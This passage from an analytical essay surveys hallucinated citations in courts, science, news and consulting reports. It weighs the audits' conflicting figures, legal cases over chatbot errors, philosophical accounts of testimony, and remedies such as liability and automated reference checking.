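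Corrections can also leave false statements in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which lawyers admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. Their corrected version removed the quotation marks from the fabricated quotations but kept the false descriptions of what the cases had decided. A program that checks whether a case exists, or whether a quotation matches its source, would not flag such a brief.

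A judge may also have nothing to compare a false statement with. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search of published judgments by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a "tear-jerking" victim statement that would achieve the highest sentence. A judge could not look this statement up like a precedent, because only the mother could say whether it was hers.

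Charlotin's database had an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The quarterly figures began to fall in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

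Some of that fall may disappear as late entries arrive. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390. If they count cases by decision date, the other 944 cases in the database were decided before 2026. Only about 712 of those were in it at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Judges may also have stopped remarking on errors that no longer surprise them. Better models remain a plausible explanation, but we can't distinguish these causes from a list of decisions.

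A much larger study, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), searched millions of American filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no increase in defective citations. About 6 per cent were defective in every year, including the years before chatbots. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that an automated checker found more than ten citation typos that human authors had missed in appellate briefs written before language models were widespread.

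That steady 6 per cent is compatible with thousands of invented cases. Suppose lawyers file a million documents a year with ten citations each, and 6 per cent of the 10 million citations are defective. If 2,000 of the documents then gain five invented cases each, the rate rises only to 6.1 per cent. Invented cases also do more harm than wrong page numbers. A reader can usually still find a case when the page number is wrong, and Sobel and colleagues point out that imperfect citations often work in practice. But a judge or opponent may spend hours establishing that an invented case doesn't exist.

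### Science

Researchers have counted invented references more systematically in academic papers than in law, but their results differ enormously. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. A program extracted about 742,000 references and flagged those whose titles had no close match in several databases. The researchers then checked the 2,950 papers with flagged references by hand, stopping at the first reference in each that they judged to be invented. They considered only references that mentioned certain conferences or the preprint server arXiv, so their count is a minimum.

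Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, used a stricter standard for papers on computing education. They called a reference hallucinated only if it contained demonstrably false details and repeated manual searches found no matching publication. The stricter standard matters because many suspicious references weren't hallucinated. In one group of 828 that didn't match the publisher's records, 229 were correct in the paper but garbled in the publisher's database.

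The best-known audit of journals appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Their program compared each reference with the record for its identifier, then searched four databases for any that didn't match. About 91 per cent of the references it flagged as fabricated really were.

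Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured the share of 111 million references whose titles they couldn't match to any publication. The share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. They treated the earlier rate as the normal level of human and technical error and attributed the excess to language models, without trying to judge individual references. On this basis they estimate that authors added 146,932 hallucinated references to four large collections of papers in 2025.

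The table also includes three other audits. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports an audit of papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For their own analysis in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill checked by hand the 100 most suspicious of about 4,000 publications. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) audited surveys of research on language models.

| Source | Texts checked | Papers with an invented reference | Invented references |
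|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 conference papers | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 | Not counted |
| *HALLMARK* | 4,841 NeurIPS papers from 2025 | 1.1% | Not given |
| Denny and colleagues | Papers from one annual symposium | 2.3% in 2026 | 3 in 2025, 17 in 2026 |
| CIDRAP | 2.5 million biomedical papers | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 | 4,046 of 97.1 million |
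| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications from 2025 | At least 1.6% | Not counted |
| İlter | 50 survey papers | 8% (4 papers) | 0.14% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers | Not comparable | 0.21 to 1.91% in August 2025, depending on the collection |

Every audit that covers more than one year found a steep rise in invented references, but the rates are harder to reconcile. Topaz's group and Zhao's both examined PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Topaz's group found 51 invented references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. Zhao and colleagues found that 0.27 per cent of references were invented. The papers in their sample had about 51 references each, so their rate is roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, about 27 times that of Topaz's group.

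The gap exists partly because Topaz's group kept only references with a PubMed identifier, according to the letter quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit would have missed many fakes. Practical Neurology reports that the researchers didn't estimate how many fabrications their program missed. Zhao's estimate could be too high, because it assumes that only language models made references harder to match after 2022. Authors may also have begun citing more blog posts and software, for example. Zhao and colleagues tried to filter out such sources, and they consider their estimate conservative.

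İlter's paper shows that automated counts can be badly wrong. Its first version, in January 2026, reported that 17 per cent of citations in the 50 surveys could not be traced. İlter withdrew that figure in November. The program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made real identifiers look false. None of the 939 citations it labelled "phantoms" matched a fabricated reference in the surveys' source files. A new audit of those files found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references. The audit's automated first pass had classed eight of the 13 as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Two of the 13 carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so checking the identifier would have seemed to confirm them.

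Researchers also made many citation errors before language models existed. Systematic reviews cited in the *Lancet* letter found mistakes in about one in four references in medical articles. Most such mistakes are in the details of a real work. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, suspect that people rarely invent a whole reference, and know of no reports of anyone doing so. Some of the new fakes may not be honest errors by a model. Topaz's group found patterns that fit paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, but couldn't determine what caused each fabrication.

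Most affected papers contain only a little invented material. Of the 2,810 papers that Topaz's group flagged, 2,564 had one or two fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern. They also found that on arXiv, the senior authors on papers with hallucinated references had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. This may help explain why authors don't notice the errors, since people new to a field are less likely to realise that a plausible title by a famous researcher doesn't exist.

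Journals are the next safeguard. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references were still there. But a company that screens papers for publishers told Naddaf and Quill that it flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that journals stop most of them. These findings can both be true because Zhao's figure covers only preprints that journals went on to publish, and so leaves out any manuscripts that editors rejected. Editors may reject many bad manuscripts but rarely check the references in those they accept.

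After publication, almost nothing happens. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

### News

An AI assistant can attribute a false statement to a trusted news outlet without any journalist's involvement. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC studied this in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 questions that audiences had asked to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and any slant added by the assistant.

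Forty-five per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, and included claims that the cited source didn't support and answers with no source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 per cent, so the 45 per cent figure isn't a rate of false answers. Gemini raised the sourcing average, with significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with an average of about 18 per cent for the other three assistants.

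In one example, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini based its answer on a satirical radio segment, which it presented as fact and attributed to Radio France. The link it gave led to a video from *The Telegraph*. Radio France had never reported the satirical claims as news and had no chance to stop the error, but it could still lose trust as a result, since 42 per cent of British adults told the BBC that they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

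The raters worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for an audience, and asking for one broadcaster's material may have made sourcing harder than in ordinary use. Still, in the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in its earlier study to 37 per cent. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the 2025 figures, which by then described models more than a year old. The same article reports that 10 per cent of people in a large survey used chatbots for news.

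Newer tests used different questions and gave more mixed results. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. This comparison matters because people who don't ask a chatbot often use a search engine instead. However, Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement.

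Journalists and authors also pass on models' errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a reporter who covered AI and whose employer fired him for publishing quotations that a model had made up. It also mentions *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, in which *The New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations. Invented quotations are particularly hard for an editor to catch because the only record of an interview may be the reporter's notes.

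### Consultants and governments

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed a computer system that penalises people on welfare. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, as the Associated Press reported, the department released a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations hadn't changed.

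Neither Deloitte nor the department checked the references before publication. No opposing lawyer or peer reviewer examines this kind of report, and a client who pays for outside expertise may not be well placed to judge it. Rudge could judge it because he knew the field. The unchanged recommendations are only partly reassuring, because either they have lost some of their support or the invented references served no purpose in the first place.

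Zhao and colleagues also point to fake citations in a US government report on children's health. They expect such errors to be more common outside science, because readers have no index for checking each claim in a policy memo or a doctor's note. This is plausible, but their audit covers only scientific papers.

### Do the errors come back?

A published error can reach people who have never used a language model. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication but appear in the reference lists of papers. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors may copy invented references from Google Scholar or from their reference-management software, so a fake reference in a paper doesn't prove that its authors used AI. It's hard to tell how much of this copying happens, because models often repeat the same error and two authors could independently get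 the same invented title from a chatbot.

When a judge names an invented case in a ruling, the name enters the databases that lawyers search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how those databases represent "hallucinated authority". A lawyer who opens the ruling will learn that the case is fake, but a program that only looks for the name might not detect this.

Search engines that write their own answers can repeat a published falsehood more quickly. In February 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers, according to *New sources of inaccuracy?*. In January 2026, the search consultant Lily Ray published an AI-written article about a Google update that had never happened, to see whether AI Overviews would repeat it. Ray writes in *The AI Slop Loop* that she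 was alarmed by the results. These examples show how easily false text can get into an answer, but the first began as a joke and the second as a deliberate test, so neither traces a model's honest error from the original output to publication and then into a search answer.

There is even less evidence for a loop through training data. Zhao and colleagues note that developers often train models on the same open collections of papers, so future models could learn today's fake references, but they don't measure whether this has happened. They cite a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who trained each generation of models on the output of the one before. The models gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data and then degenerated, which became known as model collapse. In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that this depended on replacing the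 old data each time, and that models didn't collapse when the new text was added to the original human text. Real training data grows in much the same way, by addition, so total collapse is not the most realistic worry. But a model can still learn a few thousand false references while staying fluent and varied.

How far such references spread depends on how often people and models copy them. Suppose each invented reference leads to r further copies on average, each copy to another r, and so on. If r is below 1, the eventual number of appearances is:

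1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If each appearance of a fake paper leads to an average of r more, then nine newly invented papers produce ten appearances in all when r is 0.1 and 90 when r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the total grows without limit unless someone removes the errors. None of these audits measures r. It is probably small for most fakes, since most real papers get few citations and readers can't open a fake one, but a few could spread widely.

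Copying would also make a false reference harder to detect. A model is more likely to learn a title that twenty papers repeat than one that appears only once, and comparing several of the model's answers won't expose an error it makes every time. Searching for the reference might not help either. Zhao and colleagues counted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title, so an invented reference that enough authors had copied would have passed their audit.

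## How can sources stay trustworthy if some errors remain?

Readers of a journal article usually take the authors' word that a cited paper exists. People learn most of what they know this way, including their own date of birth. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything one person tells another. In the 18th century, David Hume argued that we can reasonably believe witnesses only because experience has taught us how often they are right. Thomas Reid thought that we may believe people until we find a reason to doubt them.

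### What a speaker offers

Doubts about a speaker usually concern sincerity or competence. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker considers speakers trustworthy on a subject if they say what they believe and their beliefs about it tend to be true. Richard Moran argues that telling someone something also involves vouching for it. Someone whose diary you read in secret may be sincere and competent, but hasn't vouched to you for what it says. If the same person tells you something directly, they are answerable to you for it, so you can complain and expect an explanation if it turns out to be false.

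A language model can be competent, at least on some subjects. It is unclear whether it can be sincere, and experimenters can test for the nearest equivalent only when its answers are stable. It can't be answerable in any ordinary sense, because it has no licence to lose and no money to pay a fine, and it can apologise for a correct answer as easily as for a wrong one.

This makes a model look more like an instrument than a witness. People rely on a thermometer because of its track record, not because they think it is sincere. Annette Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance fits this view. She wrote that Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and would have been disappointed but not betrayed if he had slept in one day. A committee of the US federal judiciary has considered treating software in a similar way. In August 2025 it published for comment a rule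 that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses.

But a thermometer has roughly the same margin of error throughout its range, and the maker can print it on the box. A language model's error rate depends heavily on the subject, and its sentences look much the same whether the rate is high or low. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller suggest an intermediate category, "quasi-testimony", for machine output that people treat much like a person's word.

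Another reply, from Philip Nickel, is that the speaker may be whoever designed or deployed the machine. An airline that puts a chatbot on its website invites customers to rely on the answers. The chatbot doesn't have to be answerable as long as the airline is. This is the most useful of these ideas in practice because it identifies someone who can correct the error and pay for it.

### Why good faith isn't enough

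Steffi sincerely but wrongly told Paul that there was no philosophy talk on Friday, and he missed it just as he would have if she had lied. Honest errors are in one respect harder to guard against than lies, because they follow no motive that a listener could allow for. By contrast, a buyer who knows that a salesman earns commission can discount his praise.

People often show when they don't know something. Someone unsure of a date tends to hesitate or say "around June", and a writer who doesn't know a subject often gets its vocabulary wrong. But a language model writes about an invented court case in the vocabulary of a real one, so readers who have learned to associate fluent prose with knowledge will trust it too much.

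Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates were a poorer guide to which answers were right than the models' internal probabilities. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately.

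Experience in a field only partly protects readers from errors. Samia Kabir and colleagues (2024) found wrong information in 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. In a test with 12 programmers, participants overlooked the wrong information 39 per cent of the time. The sample was very small and the model is long out of date. Programmers can at least run the code they are given, while someone reading about a medicine or a tax rule has no equally quick test.

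Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and, in some conditions, answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. These results support warnings about particular answers much more than they support a general notice that an AI can make mistakes. Such a notice is the same under every answer, so it can't help people tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

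### Negligence and careless speech

A standard of conduct could leave out intent if it is hard to establish and matters little to the person misled. Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that were unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised that risk. A wrong birthday picked at random is negligent, but a wrong date taken from a normally reliable encyclopaedia probably isn't. The claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is negligent if the model could have looked it up.

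An evaluator can apply this standard without settling whether a model has beliefs. Someone still has to decide what counts as "unacceptably likely", and the answer should depend on the stakes. What is feasible also changes, so the lack of a search engine excused some of a chatbot's errors in 2022 but does not excuse them in its successors. The most serious objection, which Evans and colleagues raise themselves, is that political interests could capture whatever body judges the truth and use it for censorship or propaganda.

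Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2024) propose a legal duty to tell the truth for companies that provide language models, because existing European duties of this kind cover only certain sectors and institutions. They call plausible, confident output that contains inaccuracies, misleading references or bias "careless speech", and worry about its cumulative effect on science, education and public debate.

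Many small errors injure nobody in particular, so it isn't obvious who would enforce such a duty. People also disagree about the truth on many subjects, and a company facing penalties might make its model avoid those subjects. Regulators could limit both problems by starting with claims that are easy to settle, such as whether a cited case exists. That would leave out much of what Wachter and her co-authors care about, including answers that mislead by omission.

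Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, object to making accuracy the main aim of regulation, though they don't oppose improving it. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which a more accurate system encourages uncritical reliance and weakens the checks that used to catch its errors. As an invented example, suppose a tool gets 5 per cent of its claims wrong and its users catch nine in ten of those errors. Uncaught errors then make up 0.5 per cent of its claims. If a better version gets only 1 per cent wrong, but its users relax and catch four errors in ten, the figure rises to 0.6 per cent. A regulator who counted only the tool's own errors would see a fivefold improvement.

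### Who has had to answer for a model's errors

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned Jake Moffatt, a passenger whose grandmother had died. Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could book at full price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page on Air Canada's website which stated that the airline didn't give bereavement refunds after travel.

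Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it negligently gave him false information, and that he reasonably relied on this and lost money. The tribunal found that he had shown all of these. The airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada had to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

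The chatbot in this well-known case may not have used a language model. The conversation took place on 11 November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, because it treated a chatbot and an ordinary web page in the same way.

A regional court in Munich reached a similar conclusion about Google's AI Overviews in May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). When users typed a publisher's name into Google, it suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices. It also linked the publisher to other companies, though none of the cited pages did. The first page it listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

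Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that letting users check a statement doesn't normally free anyone from liability for it. A newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The court added that the overview would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

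The court also noted that the publisher couldn't sue the cited websites, because they had never made the false claims. If Google wasn't responsible either, nobody would be. This is the strongest argument in the judgment, and it applies to any system that combines several sources into a claim found in none of them. The rule the court applied doesn't require fault, but the court ordered Google only to stop making most of the disputed claims, not to pay compensation. It didn't decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained and a similar overview had appeared eight days later.

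Google said it would appeal the ruling, Connor reported for the broadcaster DW. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on such liability and lists related decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, the last of which can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. But four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's complaint about AI-generated search results on imitation fragrances. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin court thought users understood the text as a summary of other websites. It was applying trademark and competition law, so the two rulings are compatible, although they differ on how users understand an AI overview.

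American law has so far been more favorable to developers. *Walters v. OpenAI* arose after ChatGPT generated a claim, in response to the journalist Frederick Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the claim was false. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, as Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT could produce fabricated information, wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

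The court's treatment of fault will probably matter more in later cases. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a program it knew would make mistakes. The court answered that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every error "no matter the care it took". Walters had presented no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. Under this approach, a developer that takes reasonable care isn't liable for the errors that remain. One drawback, Goldman notes, is that a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

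Tedone (2026) questions whether warnings will keep protecting developers as models become more accurate and people trust them more. The facts of *Walters* were also unusually favourable to OpenAI, since the only reader didn't believe the claim. PPC Land reports that in a Minnesota lawsuit, the solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading false output from Google's AI that the state attorney general had sued the company. If Wolf River can prove this, its case will have readers who believed the claim and a financial loss, both of which *Walters* lacked.

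The activist Robby Starbuck is also suing Google because its former chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. The ruling lets Starbuck seek evidence but doesn't decide whether Google is liable. He alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. He will need better evidence, because a chatbot's account of its own design may be another hallucination.

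People can complain under European data-protection law without proving lost income or a damaged reputation. Fortune (2025) reported that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The privacy group noyb filed its *Complaint* (2025) for him with Norway's data-protection authority, relying on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. The Munich publisher couldn't use the GDPR, which protects only individuals.

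OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it had since added web search to the version of ChatGPT in the complaint. noyb agrees that the false claims stopped after that change, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Decoder tried several chatbots and couldn't reproduce the claims. The complaint is an allegation, not a ruling, but it raises the question of how a company can correct a false statement that exists only as a tendency in billions of parameters. Better answers don't settle that question, because search makes the model less likely to produce the statement but doesn't remove whatever led to it.

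### What institutions ask of their contributors

Most courts, archives and encyclopaedias have made the person who submits a text responsible for checking it. American federal rules already required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, told lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its output. A federal appeals court proposed a similar rule and dropped it in 2024. Canada's Federal Court asks parties to declare AI-generated content in their documents, so judges at least know where to look.

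England's High Court decided in June 2025 that guidance alone was not enough. It warned that lawyers who cite invented cases risk contempt proceedings and, at worst, referral to the police. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps. Charlotin's list of court cases has grown a great deal since then, so penalties haven't stopped the problem, although there might have been more cases without them.

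Since 2023 arXiv has held that each author is fully responsible for a paper's contents, including incorrect references, however they were produced. ICLR, a leading AI conference, required authors to disclose their use of language models for its 2026 meeting and allowed organisers to reject offending papers without review. Under these rules, an editor who finds an invented reference doesn't have to establish whether the author meant to deceive.

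Wikipedia mostly doesn't know its contributors' real names, so it can't rely on professional penalties. Instead, it penalizes the text, which is the only thing it reliably controls. Its long-standing policy is that whoever adds a claim must be able to support it with a published source. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have also been able to quickly delete a page that shows clear signs, such as invented references, that a language model wrote it and nobody reviewed it.

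### Who pays for the checking

Suppose checking a reference takes a minute and relying on an invented one wastes an hour. If 5 per cent of references are fake, a reader who skips the check loses three minutes on average, so it makes sense to check. If 0.5 per cent are fake, the average loss is 18 seconds, and a sensible reader won't bother. But if 1,000 people rely on the same reference, their expected losses add up to five hours, which the author could have prevented by checking it for one minute.

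That is a good reason to put the duty on authors, but when errors are very rare, even a conscientious editor will find it hard to justify checking references by hand. Topaz's group found about one invented reference in 24,000. At a minute per reference, an editor would work for about 400 hours to find one. Zhao and colleagues estimated a much higher rate for the same archive, at which it would take about six hours.

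People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022), 181 recruiters assessed job applications with the help of an AI. Those with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with a worse one, apparently because they put in less effort. Neither experiment involved reading a chatbot's answers, but both suggest that an instruction to "verify everything" will work least well when the model is nearly always right.

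| Remedy | Who does the checking | What happens when errors are rare |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Each reader | Most readers stop checking |
| Duty on whoever signs | Author or lawyer | A penalty keeps up the incentive, but attention still fades |
| Liability of the provider | Developer or the company using the model | Works for errors that victims notice and can prove |
| Automatic check | Developer, journal or court | Doesn't tire, but covers only some kinds of error |
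| Independent testing | Charity or researchers | Needs ever larger samples, and corrects no individual answer |

Liability gives a company a reason to reduce errors that readers no longer look for, but only if the company has to pay for them. Moffatt waited 15 months for his C$812.02, and many people would have given up. Most victims of a false answer never learn that it was false. Companies will therefore pay for only a fraction of the harm unless regulators can also act on error rates measured across many answers. Strict liability could go too far, however. The law firm Grünecker warns that treating every generated response as the provider's own statement could lead to overly restrictive moderation.

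Outside testing could supply such measurements. Full Fact argues that AI companies shouldn't grade their own chatbots, and it plans more chatbot assessments over the coming year. It also scores whether an answer cites good sources and acknowledges its limits, which affects how easily a reader can check the answer. But a charity checking by hand can cover only a tiny share of what chatbots produce.

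Automatic checks are the easiest remedy for invented references, because a program checks the last reference as thoroughly as the first. If a journal ran one on every submission, its editors could concentrate on the harder question of whether a real source supports the claim. Some airport X-ray machines test screeners by inserting images of weapons into pictures of ordinary bags and recording whether the screener notices. A journal could keep its editors alert in the same way, by planting false citations in a few manuscripts and removing them before publication.
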